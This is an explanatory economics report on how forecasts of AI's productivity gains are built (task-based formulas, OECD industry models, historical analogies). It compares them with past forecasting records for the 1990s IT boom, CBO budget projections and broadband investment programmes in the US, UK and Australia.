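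In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks, firms use it 40 percent of the time, and each use lowers costs by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36 percent. With a labour share of 0.6:

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.6 ≈ 0.032

In one scenario from Korinek and colleagues, total factor productivity (TFP) is about 3 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. AI is then doing 12 percent of the economy's work, compared with the 4.6 percent that Acemoglu's inputs imply after a decade. In the other scenarios, the TFP gain is 0.7 or 13.4 percent. Korinek and colleagues don't give probabilities for the scenarios.

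### Models with many industries

In *Miracle or Myth* (2024), OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief calculate the gains industry by industry, combining the gain on individual tasks with each industry's exposure to AI and likely adoption of it. They assume a task-level gain of 30 percent, the average of the four most precise estimates they found, according to slides from the OECD's *KI Forum*. They then put the results into a model in which industries buy from each other.

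This has two effects. Savings spread to other industries, so if AI makes accounting cheaper, hospitals and builders that pay for accounting also save money. But uneven progress can slow overall growth, which economists call the Baumol effect. For example, if an economy spends half its income on office services and half on personal care, and productivity grows by 4 percent a year in office services and not at all in care, overall growth starts at 2 percent. As office services get cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on them. If that share falls to 30 percent, overall growth falls to 1.2 percent, even though productivity in office services is still growing by 4 percent a year.

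In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) modelled 65 American industries and found that the Baumol effect had only a limited effect on their estimates. AI could still add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work.

Adoption matters much more. The OECD's G7 scenarios assume slow, medium or fast adoption, as Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) explain in a policy brief. The highest estimate for labour productivity rose from 0.9 pp a year in the 2024 paper to 1.3 pp in the new version, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. For the new version, the OECD updated its adoption paths and made its measures of current adoption more comparable between countries.

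The IMF's range for world growth also depends partly on adoption, but a world estimate has to account for trade as well. A country that uses little AI can still benefit by importing services that AI has made cheaper elsewhere, though its exporters may lose business to foreign firms that use more AI.

Forecasters can also start from company investment. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, describes a central estimate that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's talk announcement, *Distinguished Visiting Speaker*. The estimate relies on recent trends in spending on software, research and other intangible assets. It mainly assumes that this investment will keep producing similar returns.

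### Comparisons with electricity and computing

The simplest method is to assume that AI will raise productivity growth by as much as an earlier technology did. Aghion and Bunel did this alongside their task-based estimate. In Europe, labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 percent a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1 percent in 1921–32, when factories were adopting electricity, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 percent in 1984–95 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007, when computers and the internet were spreading, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. They therefore expect AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

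This method avoids guessing exposure or adoption, since the historical figures already include slow adopters and failed projects. But it assumes that the earlier technology caused the whole speed-up and that AI is equally important. The result also depends on the years chosen. Comparing the computing boom with the slower years that followed, when growth was 1.0 percent, gives a difference of 1.2 percentage points rather than 0.8.

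The timing is even less certain. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, partly because factories had to replace the central shaft that drove all their machines with separate motors. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that the gains from AI should arrive in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s.

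Over longer periods, the forecast can depend on what AI is compared to. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) modelled world growth up to 2100 in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. In their model, income per person at the end of the century grows by 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.1 percent if AI resembles computing, and 4.1 percent if it resembles the Industrial Revolution. They treat the two AI figures as lower and upper bounds because published studies disagree too much to settle on one.

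### What the formula leaves out

Because Acemoglu's formula measures TFP, it leaves out the growth that comes from extra equipment. In the OECD's 2024 figures, the gain in labour productivity is about one and a half times the gain in TFP. In the middle scenario from Korinek and colleagues, TFP rises by 3.1 percent but GDP rises by 8.3 percent. Most of the difference comes from a capital stock that is 13.8 percent larger:

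3.1 + (0.4 × 13.8) ≈ 8.6

Slightly higher unemployment accounts for much of the remaining difference. The effect is so strong because AI replaces people on many tasks in this scenario, and firms need computers to do those tasks. The effect also depends on investment rising quickly. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a larger rise in investment than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They assume this because companies can build data centres within a year or two and raise money for them worldwide.

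Extra investment doesn't explain why forecasts differ so much. At the OECD's ratio, Acemoglu's 0.7 percent TFP gain becomes a labour productivity gain of only about 1 percent over ten years. At the same ratio, the 1.5 percentage points a year that the British government quotes is equivalent to about 1 percentage point of TFP growth a year, or 10 percent over ten years. To reach that, firms would have to use AI on 73 percent of exposed tasks, even with the high exposure and savings that Aghion and Bunel assume.

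Better AI models would also raise the estimate. The formula can account for them only if the forecaster raises the inputs, and Acemoglu's inputs come from systems that existed by early 2024. Most of the gain may come from later improvements. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing by switching and saves money only as the machine gets better or cheaper.

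Faster research would also raise growth. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu for setting aside the most important ways AI could affect the economy. Aghion and Bunel leave research out of their figure too, and say this could make it too low. The effect may be small by 2030. In the most extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, because physical experiments still take time and new ideas get harder to find. But their model does not let better research speed up automation. That feedback could matter far more, and it drives models of explosive growth. They call their estimate a likely lower bound.

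New tasks could raise or lower the figure. If AI leads to new products and jobs, output should rise by more than the formula predicts. But Acemoglu has warned that some new tasks could be harmful to society, in which case GDP would rise without people being better off. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, new tasks for people make GDP grow more slowly. These tasks keep workers in jobs that machines would otherwise take over, so firms invest less, but workers receive a larger share of the income.

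Adjustment costs lower the estimate, at least for the first several years. Firms have to retrain staff and reorganise their work, and the hours they spend on this count as input long before they produce anything. People who lose office jobs may need months to find other work. Aghion and Bunel add that a few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI requires, and could keep out new competitors. Acemoglu's low adoption figure may already account for some of these delays, but the 20 percent estimate does not account for any of them.

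Better forecasts of AI progress would settle only part of the disagreement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

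## Did official forecasters foresee the productivity boom of the information-technology era, and its end?

Some AI forecasts assume a repeat of the computing boom of 1995 to 2004, when American productivity grew almost twice as fast as in the two decades before. Official forecasters did not predict that boom. By 2001 they had recognised it and expected most of the faster growth to last another ten years. Growth slowed around 2004, and they took years to recognise the slowdown too.

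### Slow growth in the computer age

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The mismatch became known as the Solow paradox. American firms had been buying computers since the 1950s, yet growth in output per hour fell from about 3 percent a year before the mid-1960s to about 1½ percent in the 1970s (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004, *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*). Oliner and Sichel (2000) note in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* that earlier work had found only a modest effect of information technology (IT) on growth through the early 1990s.

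Between 1983 and 1991 the White House Council of Economic Advisers expected productivity growth to recover, projecting 1.8 to 2.1 percent a year, well above the actual rate at the time. By 1995 the council had cut its projection to 1.2 percent, and CBO's was 1.3 percent. As late as 1997 Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, put the trend at 1.1 percent, the average for the previous 23 years.

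These low projections appeared alongside optimistic talk about technology and investment. The Clinton administration's *Economic Report of the President* (1996) described soaring investment as the basis for future gains, but still projected productivity growth of only 1.2 percent a year. Productivity grew faster than that.

### How forecasters missed the acceleration

The table gives long-run projections of annual labour productivity growth, in percent, that Edge and colleagues collected from documents published each January or February. CBO and the private economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters looked about ten years ahead, and the White House looked six to nine years ahead.

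| Published in | CBO | White House | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Economists now date the acceleration to the mid-1990s, but in 1997 all three projections were at or below their 1995 level. CBO expected GDP to grow by 2.1 percent a year over the next decade, but it grew by more than 3 percent.

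Forecasters understandably missed the boom, because it wasn't yet in the data. In January 1997, official figures showed productivity growth of 0.2 percent for 1995 and 0.7 percent for 1996, which looked like a slowdown. Two years later, statisticians had raised the 1996 figure to 2.5 percent.

Some of the jump in projections in 2000 came from the statistics agency's decision to start counting software as part of GDP in late 1999. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, published in January 2001, attributes about 0.3 percentage points of the rise in its ten-year GDP projection between 1999 and 2000 to this change in definition. The rest, about 0.2 percentage points, came from other changes.

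In 1997 Congress and the president agreed to balance the federal budget by 2002, but it went into surplus in 1998. According to CBO, its revenue forecasts from 1996 to 1999 were the only ones in its record that were more than 5 percent too low for the following fiscal year, excluding the effects of new laws. A stock-market boom and rapid income growth among the highest-taxed households also raised revenue, so productivity explains only part of the error.

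### How quickly forecasters learn

Edge and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could explain these projections. They rebuilt the productivity figures that were available each January and fed them into this formula, a version of what statisticians call a Kalman filter:

new trend estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

The forecaster treats most of any surprise as noise and moves the long-run estimate by about a ninth of it. For example, the rule put trend growth at 1.9 percent in January 2000. A year later the first figures for 2000 showed productivity growth of 4.4 percent:

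1.9 + 0.115 × (4.4 − 1.9) ≈ 2.2

The weight is small because the typical yearly swing in productivity growth is about as large as the lasting shifts of the 1970s and 1990s, so a single good year is weak evidence about the trend. The weight of 0.115 comes from earlier statistical work on how much of the variation in growth lasts.

The rule closely reproduced the movements in the professional survey, including the dips in 1997 and 2002. It also matched most of the White House's downward revisions in the 1970s, when the council took until 1979 to cut its estimate from 2.8 to 1.5 percent. In both decades economists took about five years to recognise the size of the change.

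The formula implies a similar delay. If trend growth changes permanently, the remaining error shrinks by 11.5 percent a year, so the forecaster needs almost six years to correct half of the original error. After ten years, about 30 percent remains.

Better data would have helped only modestly. When Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the revised figures available in 2004, the false dip of 1997 almost disappeared, but the estimate still rose only from 1.7 percent in 1995 to 1.9 percent in 2000. Even then, a cautious forecaster would have needed several more years to be convinced.

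The rule does not fit every period. In the 1980s it would have given estimates of 1.1 to 1.6 percent, while the White House projected up to a percentage point more. The right weight is also uncertain. One study that Edge and colleagues draw on could not rule out a weight of zero, which would mean that forecasters should never update their estimate.

### What economists credited to IT

By 2000 economists had started to explain the boom. Oliner and Sichel used growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources as described earlier for TFP. They found that IT explained about two-thirds of the speed-up in labour productivity between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Part of this came from businesses using more computers, software and communications equipment, and the rest came from the computer industry becoming more efficient at making computers and the chips inside them.

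In the same year, Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh published *Raising the Speed Limit*, which also gave IT a central role. They attributed faster economic growth to rapid investment, an increase in total hours worked and faster TFP growth. They found large efficiency gains among the firms that made IT, but little sign that IT made the industries that used it more efficient, beyond what the equipment itself contributed.

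If the boom depended on computers getting cheaper ever faster, it could end when prices stopped falling so quickly. Issues in Science and Technology's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age* describes a growing consensus that falling IT prices were the key to the boom, and a strenuous debate about whether the gains could last. CBO assumed that productivity gains in making computers would keep adding 0.2 percentage points to annual TFP growth for ten years, even though it thought temporary market conditions had caused some of the recent price falls.

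Firms cut back on IT after the dot-com crash, yet productivity grew by 4.8 percent in 2002 and 4.2 percent in 2003, according to the figures available in early 2004. Some economists concluded that firms were still learning to use equipment they had bought earlier, while others thought firms were cutting costs under pressure to restore profits. Forecasters can use growth accounting to measure how much equipment contributed in a given year, but not to predict how long the gains will continue.

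### The $5.6 trillion surplus

In January 2001 CBO projected that budget surpluses would total $5.6 trillion over 2002–2011 and would be large enough by 2006 to pay off all the public debt the government could redeem.

In this projection, CBO assumed that labour productivity would grow by 2.7 percent a year. It had grown by 1.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1995 and by 2.9 percent a year since 1995, so CBO was treating six-sevenths of the speed-up as permanent. CBO also assumed that TFP would grow by 1.5 percent a year for the next decade, the same rate it estimated for the previous five years. But it treated the surge in the year to mid-2000, when productivity rose by 5.0 percent, as temporary.

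*CBO Assumes Faster Economic Growth than It Had Previously* (2001), by the budget-policy think tank CBPP, calculated that the faster growth CBO assumed accounted for at least $1.1 trillion of the $3.1 trillion surplus projected outside Social Security, the public pension system.

CBO warned that its projections relied on only a few years of faster growth, and it published two alternative scenarios without giving their probabilities. If productivity growth fell back to 1.5 percent, and tax receipts and health costs also turned out badly, the ten-year surplus would be $1.6 trillion. If productivity growth reached 3.2 percent and the other assumptions turned out well, the surplus would be $8.9 trillion.

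The actual result was far worse than either. CBO (2011) estimated that the government would run deficits totalling $6.2 trillion over the ten years, a change of $11.8 trillion from the original projection. The table divides up the change:

| Cause | Effect on the budget ($ trillion) |
|---|---|
| Tax cuts and other revenue laws | −2.8 |
| Laws raising annually approved spending, including for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan | −2.9 |
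| Laws raising benefits and other automatic spending | −1.4 |
| Interest on the debt created by these laws | −1.4 |
| Economic and technical errors | −3.3 |

New laws therefore caused about 72 percent of the change. Without them, the same economy would have produced a surplus of around $2.3 trillion. The laws would have led to a deficit of $2.9 trillion even if the forecast had been accurate. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) similarly found that, had CBO's projection been accurate, the budget would still have been in deficit every year from 2003 to 2006.

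The split is rough because CBO used its estimate from when each law was passed. For example, it recorded the 2008 bank rescue programme as costing $189 billion. It later lowered that estimate to $19 billion and counted the correction as a technical change.

Recessions explain much of the remaining $3.3 trillion. CBO expected GDP to grow by 2.4 percent in 2001, but a recession began that March. Economic and technical errors cost about $980 billion in 2002–2004, only $11 billion in 2007, and $1.9 trillion in 2009–2011, after the financial crisis. If CBO had mainly overestimated productivity growth, the annual losses should have kept growing as the economy fell further behind the projected path. The housing boom probably hid some of the shortfall in the middle years by raising tax receipts, but that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

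The productivity assumption was only slightly too high. According to later figures, output per hour grew by roughly 2.4 percent a year from 2001 to 2011, about 0.3 percentage points less than assumed. Growth came that close because the boom continued until about 2004 and firms cut staff faster than output in the financial crisis. CBO estimated that each 0.1 percentage point of lost annual GDP growth would cost the budget about $245 billion over the decade. Even if the whole productivity shortfall had carried over to GDP, it would explain only about $700 billion of the $11.8 trillion. The actual cost was probably smaller, since productivity exceeded the projection in the early years.

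CBO quickly lowered its projection of productivity growth, to 2.2 percent by January 2002. That month, CBO (2002) projected a ten-year surplus of $1.6 trillion, $4 trillion less than before. CBPP (2002) attributed $2.4 trillion of the drop to new laws and $0.9 trillion to the new economic forecast, so the lost surplus is weak evidence that budget offices expect too much from new technology.

### The slowdown after 2004

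The forecasts of 2004 look worse. After two years of very fast growth, professional forecasters expected productivity to grow by 2.6 percent a year over the following decade, the highest forecast since the survey first included the question in 1992. The US Energy Information Administration, which needs long-run growth projections to estimate energy demand, also expected the gains to last. *Outlook for Labor Productivity Growth*, published in its *Annual Energy Outlook* for 2004, projected growth of 2.25 percent a year until 2025, with a low case of 1.82 percent.

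Productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2019, below even the low case. The slowdown was hard to see at first because growth had only just begun to weaken when the financial crisis hit, and layoffs then pushed output per hour up sharply in 2009 and 2010. Anyone looking at those figures could easily have concluded that the boom was continuing and only the recession was holding the economy back.

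In 2014 John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, published evidence that the slowdown had begun before the crisis and was concentrated in industries that produced IT or used it heavily. By then CBO had cut its 2007 projection of potential output in 2017 by about 7 percent, partly because it had reassessed trends that predated the recession.

Slower TFP growth was only one reason CBO lowered its estimates of potential growth. *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP*, from CEPR, another Washington think tank, compares CBO's estimates with its projections from a decade earlier. CBO had expected TFP to grow 1.50 percent a year but later put the figure at 1.33 percent, which lowered potential growth in the nonfarm business sector by about 0.17 percentage points. Weak investment lowered it by 0.37 percentage points, more than twice as much. CEPR links the weak investment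 to the housing collapse and the long period of high unemployment that followed.

The rule from Edge and colleagues suggests that such a delay was normal. Suppose trend growth fell from 2.6 percent to 1.5 percent in 2004, and productivity then grew by 1.5 percent every year. A forecaster using the rule would still have projected 2.1 percent after five years and 1.8 percent after ten. The jump in productivity during the recession would have slowed the forecaster's adjustment further.

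### Europe's 3 percent

European governments tried to produce a similar boom. At a summit in Lisbon in March 2000, EU leaders adopted a ten-year strategy to make the EU the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy. They said growth of around 3 percent a year "should be a realistic prospect" if governments made the planned reforms and kept their economies stable.

EU growth averaged under 2 percent a year over the first five years and less than 1.5 percent over the whole decade, which included the deep recession of 2009. The 3 percent was an estimate of potential growth rather than a baseline forecast. Governments did not carry out many of the reforms, and a 2004 review led by Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, criticised them for this.

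Unfinished reforms were only part of Europe's problem. In *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (2008), Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer compared productivity growth before and after 1995. Annual growth rose from 1.2 to 2.3 percent in the United States but fell from 2.4 to 1.5 percent in the fifteen older EU members, even though European firms could buy the same computers. The researchers traced most of the gap to market services, such as shops, wholesalers, finance and business services, where American firms had much larger productivity gains.

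Management may be part of the explanation. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied workplaces in Britain and found that those owned by American multinationals got more productivity from IT than those owned by other multinationals. Workplaces that American firms took over also improved. The economists pointed to how American firms hired, promoted and rewarded their staff. British laws can't explain the difference, because all the workplaces were in Britain.

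Other economists blamed regulation. In several European countries, planning rules made it hard to open large stores, and strict employment laws made it expensive to reorganise work around new systems. The effects of these rules are hard to separate because countries that regulated shops heavily often regulated employment heavily too. If management or regulation explains much of the gap, a forecaster who predicted exactly how good computers would become could still have been badly wrong about Europe.

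### Why the errors ran both ways

In 1997 CBO projected that American productivity would grow 1.2 percent a year, but growth over the next decade was above 2.5 percent a year. In 2004 the professional forecasters projected 2.6 percent, which was about one percentage point too high, and CBO projected 2.2 percent, which was about 0.7 points too high. The forecasts were too low after two decades of slow growth and too high after several years of fast growth. A reliance on recent growth can explain errors in both directions, while a general preference for optimism can't.

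Private forecasters, who had no budget to defend, made much the same mistakes as official ones. In CBO's comparison of two-year forecasts made between 1982 and 1999, its errors were similar to those of the White House and the average private forecaster. CBO's and private forecasters' long-run projections also rose together. Private forecasters expected GDP to grow 2.3 percent a year over the following decade when surveyed in October 1996, and 3.3 percent in October 2000, each time slightly more than CBO projected the following January.

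Edge and colleagues also tried a weight of 0.22, which makes the forecaster respond almost twice as strongly to each year's data. That forecaster would have recognised the boom a little sooner, estimating 2.1 percent in 2000 instead of 1.9, but would have overestimated later growth by more. By January 2004 the estimate would have reached 3.2 percent, about twice the rate at which productivity grew over the following fifteen years.

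## Did broadband bring the growth that governments were promised?

Broadband is a closer precedent for today's AI estimates than the IT boom, because forecasters tried to calculate what one technology would add to the economy and governments used their estimates to justify spending billions on it. Researchers have since evaluated some of the results and mostly found real gains, but much smaller than forecast.

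### The $500 billion opportunity

*The $500 Billion Opportunity* (Crandall and Jackson, 2001), a study supported by the telephone company Verizon, estimated that broadband could be worth about $400 billion a year to Americans, or roughly 4 percent of GDP at the time. That assumed 94 percent of households would have broadband, which might take 15 to 25 years. The $500 billion in the title is a one-off sum, the estimated present value of much faster adoption, with $420 billion going to consumers and $80 billion to producers.

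Others soon misreported this sum. The 2001 CIOL news report *Broadband could add $500 b to US economy* gave it as as much as $500 billion every year, and a later World Bank chapter described it as $300 billion to $500 billion of GDP by 2006. But about three quarters of the annual benefit was consumer surplus, which GDP does not include. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people are willing to pay for something and what it costs them.

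In 2008 the lobby group Connected Nation produced another large estimate, that the United States would gain $134 billion a year if broadband adoption rose by seven percentage points nationally. The group had run a programme to spread broadband in Kentucky, surveyed residents about the time and travel they saved, and extrapolated the results to every state, as Government Technology's *Broadband Legislation Would Provide Economic Stimulus* describes. According to the breakdown in Benton's *Economic Development and Job Creation*, savings on driving, health care and carbon made up only about $7 billion of the total. Nearly all the rest must therefore have come from 2.4 million extra jobs and the value of 3.8 billion hours saved.

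*The Broadband Bonus* (Greenstein and McDevitt, 2009) measured what broadband added to the US economy between 1999 and 2006. It counted only gains beyond dial-up, since most households that bought broadband already had internet access. In 2006 broadband brought in $28 billion of revenue, of which households paid $20 billion to $22 billion. Much of that replaced spending on dial-up and second phone lines, leaving $8.3 billion to $10.6 billion of new GDP. Consumers gained another $4.8 billion to $6.7 billion in surplus. *Overselling Broadband* (Kenny, 2011) puts the new GDP and consumer surplus together at a little over 0.1 percent of US GDP.

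Nearly half of American households had broadband by then. Crandall and Jackson had estimated that 50 percent adoption would bring consumers benefits of about $100 billion a year, at least 15 times what Greenstein and McDevitt found. Some of the gap comes from definitions. Crandall and Jackson counted the whole value of a fast connection, including what dial-up would have provided anyway, and they were describing a mature market with services that barely existed in 2006. Greenstein and McDevitt left out business use and the gains to companies such as Google and Amazon. Even so, Kenny reports that when Crandall and two colleagues compared American states between 2003 and 2005, they found no relationship between broadband subscriptions and output.

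### The World Bank's 1.38

The most influential estimate came from a 2009 World Bank chapter by Christine Qiang and Carlo Rossotto. They compared about 120 countries to see whether those with more broadband had grown faster, controlling for initial income, investment, schooling and region. An extra 10 broadband subscribers per 100 people was associated with 1.21 percentage points more annual growth in GDP per person in rich countries and 1.38 points more in developing ones. The result for developing countries was statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level.

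A year later the UN-backed Broadband Commission, which campaigns for wider access, told world leaders that every 10 percent increase in broadband penetration could be expected to add 1.3 percent to growth. Kenny traced the evidence behind a later commission report and found that three of the nine studies of broadband and growth in its main table simply reused the World Bank coefficient. Nigeria's 2013 broadband plan also repeated the figure, and oAfrica, a site covering African internet policy, wrote of "the popular 1.38%".

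The commission's version of the estimate also replaced the World Bank's increase of 10 percentage points in broadband penetration with an increase of 10 percent. In a country with 3 subscribers per 100 people, a 10 percent increase adds only 0.3 subscribers per 100. At the World Bank's rate, that would raise growth by about 0.04 percentage points.

Even when quoted correctly, the coefficient can't show that broadband caused the growth. Countries that are rich or growing fast can afford to build networks early, so growth may have brought the broadband. The dates make this especially likely. Qiang and Rossotto used average growth from 1980 to 2006, but their broadband data begin in 1998, and most of the growth happened before anyone could subscribe. They acknowledged the problem, and their statistical test for it did not detect reverse causality. In a simple check, Kenny compared broadband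 in 2001 with growth over the next five years in 129 countries and found a weak negative relationship.

The coefficient also implies an implausibly large effect. By 2006, 18.6 percent of people in developed countries had broadband, which at that rate would have added about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth. Those countries had grown by an average of only 2.1 percent a year since 1980, so the coefficient implies that they would have stopped growing without broadband. American productivity growth also slowed after 2004, while broadband was still spreading quickly.

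The best evidence that broadband did raise growth comes from *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth* (Czernich, Falck and colleagues, 2009). Early broadband ran over existing telephone and cable-television lines, so countries with more of those lines could adopt it faster. The researchers used these older networks to predict how much broadband each OECD country would have between 1996 and 2007, then tested whether higher predicted amounts went with faster growth. This method, called instrumental variables, is meant to remove the effect of growth on broadband. It gave an estimate of 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points of extra annual growth for every 10 percentage points of broadband penetration, so correcting for reverse causality did not make the estimate smaller.

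The method works only if the old networks affected later growth through broadband alone. Czernich and colleagues allowed for fixed differences between countries, but places with good phone and cable networks may also have gained more from computers, mobile phones or dial-up during those years. *Broadband infrastructure and knowledge-based economic growth* (2009), a summary of the same research from Germany's Ifo Institute, reports that income per person was 2.7 to 3.9 percent higher after a country introduced broadband. Spread over the 11 years studied, that is 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year. This would be a large gain for one technology, but far less than a permanent extra percentage point of growth for every tenth of the population connected.

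Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. Studying Chinese cities between 2005 and 2019, Cai and Wu found that a 10 percentage point rise in broadband penetration was associated with about 0.4 percentage points more growth, a third of the World Bank's figure. They calculated that even this would give a 21 percent annual return on the infrastructure, so a project can be worth building even if its growth forecast is three times too high. *Go for Gigabit?*, a study of EU countries from 2003 to 2015, is more relevant to governments paying to upgrade networks. It found that the largest gains came from basic broadband and that fibre added only a little more. Estimates from the years when people were replacing dial-up are therefore a poor guide to what a faster connection is worth to somebody who already has broadband.

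### Connections without changes in how firms work

Studies of individual firms help explain why the national gains were modest. Timothy DeStefano, Richard Kneller and Jonathan Timmis (2018) studied British firms as the first generation of broadband reached them. Broadband raised the firms' sales and employment but did not make them more productive. A connected firm that wins customers from a competitor increases its own sales but may not increase national output.

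Richard Fabling and Arthur Grimes studied whether fibre raised productivity in New Zealand. The government had connected schools first, so firms near a school tended to get fibre earlier for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. This let them separate the effect of fibre from the tendency of well-run firms to adopt it. On average, fibre had no detectable effect on productivity or employment, but firms that also reorganised their work to get more out of IT seemed to gain, at least in some industries. This fits the earlier finding that American-owned workplaces in Britain got more out of IT because of how they managed their staff.

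This result is a problem for AI forecasts that apply an average saving from experiments to all the work firms do with AI. If most of the gain goes to the minority of firms that reorganise, a forecaster could predict adoption correctly and still greatly overestimate the productivity gain.

### Britain's £20 for every £1

The British government began subsidising superfast broadband in 2010 for places that companies would not reach on their own. It commissioned a forecast from consultants and economists, SQW's *UK Broadband Impact Study* (2013). Their model assumed that doubling a firm's connection speed would make it 0.3 percent more productive over the next three years. The consultants called this assumption highly uncertain, but most of the projected gain depended on it.

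SQW estimated that by 2024 faster broadband would add about £17 billion a year to gross value added, a measure of output close to GDP, or about 0.07 percentage points of growth a year. Only £6.3 billion of that, or 0.03 percentage points, would come from the subsidised programmes, and the rest would come from upgrades that companies were making anyway. SQW also projected that the programmes would return £20 for every £1 of public money, and the government put that ratio in its press release. Parallel Parliament's *Broadband* (2015) records a ministerial answer on the benefits of superfast broadband that began with the £17 billion total rather than the programmes' share.

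By the end of 2017 superfast broadband was available to 95 percent of homes and businesses, as the government had promised. In 2018 the government announced that this had brought local businesses £9 billion of extra turnover, according to Fibre Systems' *UK government cites superfast broadband delivery key surge business turnover*. But turnover includes what firms spend on supplies, and some of the increase came at the expense of firms elsewhere. For the country as a whole, DCMS's *Superfast Broadband Programme Evaluation*, a summary from the department in charge, puts the productivity gain at £691 million by 2016 and £1.1 billion by 2019. The broadband news site ISPreview makes clear that the second figure is a total for 2012 to 2019.

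Comparing that £1.1 billion with the £17 billion would be unfair, because the £17 billion covers all faster broadband and is an annual figure for 2024. The benefit-to-cost ratios are a better comparison, but they also need adjusting.

The first adjustment is for time, because SQW's £20 covers 2009 to 2024 and most of the benefits arrive late. Over ten years, SQW's ratio is only 6.0, while DCMS reports 2.7 to 3.8 based on benefits up to 2019.

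The two ratios also count different benefits. SQW left out consumer surplus, while DCMS included £742 million to £1.5 billion for the value that households placed on faster connections. The published figures allow a rough correction. At the low end, benefits of about £1.84 billion (£1.1 billion plus £742 million) divided by a ratio of 2.7 imply a net public cost of about £0.68 billion. The high end gives the same cost. Productivity gains alone therefore returned:

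£1.1 billion ÷ £0.68 billion ≈ 1.6

| Benefits per £1 of public money | SQW's forecast | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| To 2024, without consumer value | 20 | not yet measured |
| About ten years, without consumer value | 6.0 | about 1.6 |
| To 2019, with consumer value | not estimated | 2.7 to 3.8 |

On comparable terms, the programme delivered about a quarter of the forecast return. Both figures are meant to measure national gains, excluding business that only moved between firms, though SQW had to assume how much would move. The true shortfall is probably larger, because the evaluation divides the benefits by net cost. That cost fell when more customers signed up than expected and operators had to return some of their subsidy. Productivity still fell short despite the higher take-up.

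SQW's forecast may yet look more accurate over the full period. If the benefits after 2019 grew as steeply as it projected, the return would rise from 1.6 to about 5 by 2024. That would be a good return on public money, but well below the range of 17 to 27 in which SQW's simulations placed 90 percent of outcomes. The simulations varied the inputs only within limits the modellers chose, so they could not cover the possibility that faster connections would do much less for most firms than the model assumed.

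The final evaluation, which used data up to late 2021, found benefits of between £1.76 and £4.57 per £1 spent, including social benefits, according to ISPreview's *BDUK Reveal Benefits and Impacts of UK Superfast Broadband Rollout* (2025). This cost-benefit analysis covered the third phase, which served the hardest-to-reach places. DCMS's *Evaluation of the Superfast Broadband Programme* (2021) puts the expected cost per home or business at £1,977 in that phase, compared with £367 in the first, so the two evaluations can't be combined into a single trend.

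### Australia builds first and counts later

An early forecast for the Australian government, which the World Bank chapter cites, was that broadband would add 0.6 percentage points a year to GDP growth through 2005. In 2009 the government announced a National Broadband Network that would take fibre to about nine in ten homes and businesses, without first carrying out a cost-benefit analysis. In its business plan of December 2010, the network company estimated that construction would cost A$35.9 billion and expected a return of about 7 percent a year. It lowered the expected return to around 3 percent in later plans.

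A business plan covers only what the company earns, so a low return does not prove that the network was a bad idea. Customers and other firms might gain a great deal that the company can't charge for. A government review in 2014 tried to count those gains by asking how much households would pay for higher speeds. Compared with stopping construction, it estimated net benefits of:

- A$24 billion if companies extended fast broadband only where it paid without subsidy
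- A$18 billion for a cheaper network that kept much of the old copper and cable
- A$2 billion for the original plan of fibre almost everywhere.

The review has weaknesses. The new government that commissioned it had campaigned for the cheaper network, and the review expected the typical household to need only 15 megabits per second in 2023. The network company started replacing many of the copper connections with fibre from 2020, so keeping copper saved less than it had seemed to. But people can need more speed than the review expected without producing more with it, and supporters of the original plan have not shown that fibre raised national productivity.

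### What GDP leaves out

Defenders of these programmes say that growth is the wrong test. People use broadband to watch films, talk to relatives and avoid trips to the bank, and most of that value never appears in GDP. They are right that this value is substantial. Speed Matters' *Americans reap $30 billion in annual broadband benefits* reports a study that estimated American households gained over $30 billion a year in 2008. That is several times what Greenstein and McDevitt found for 2006, but less than a third of what Crandall and Jackson had predicted for 50 percent adoption.

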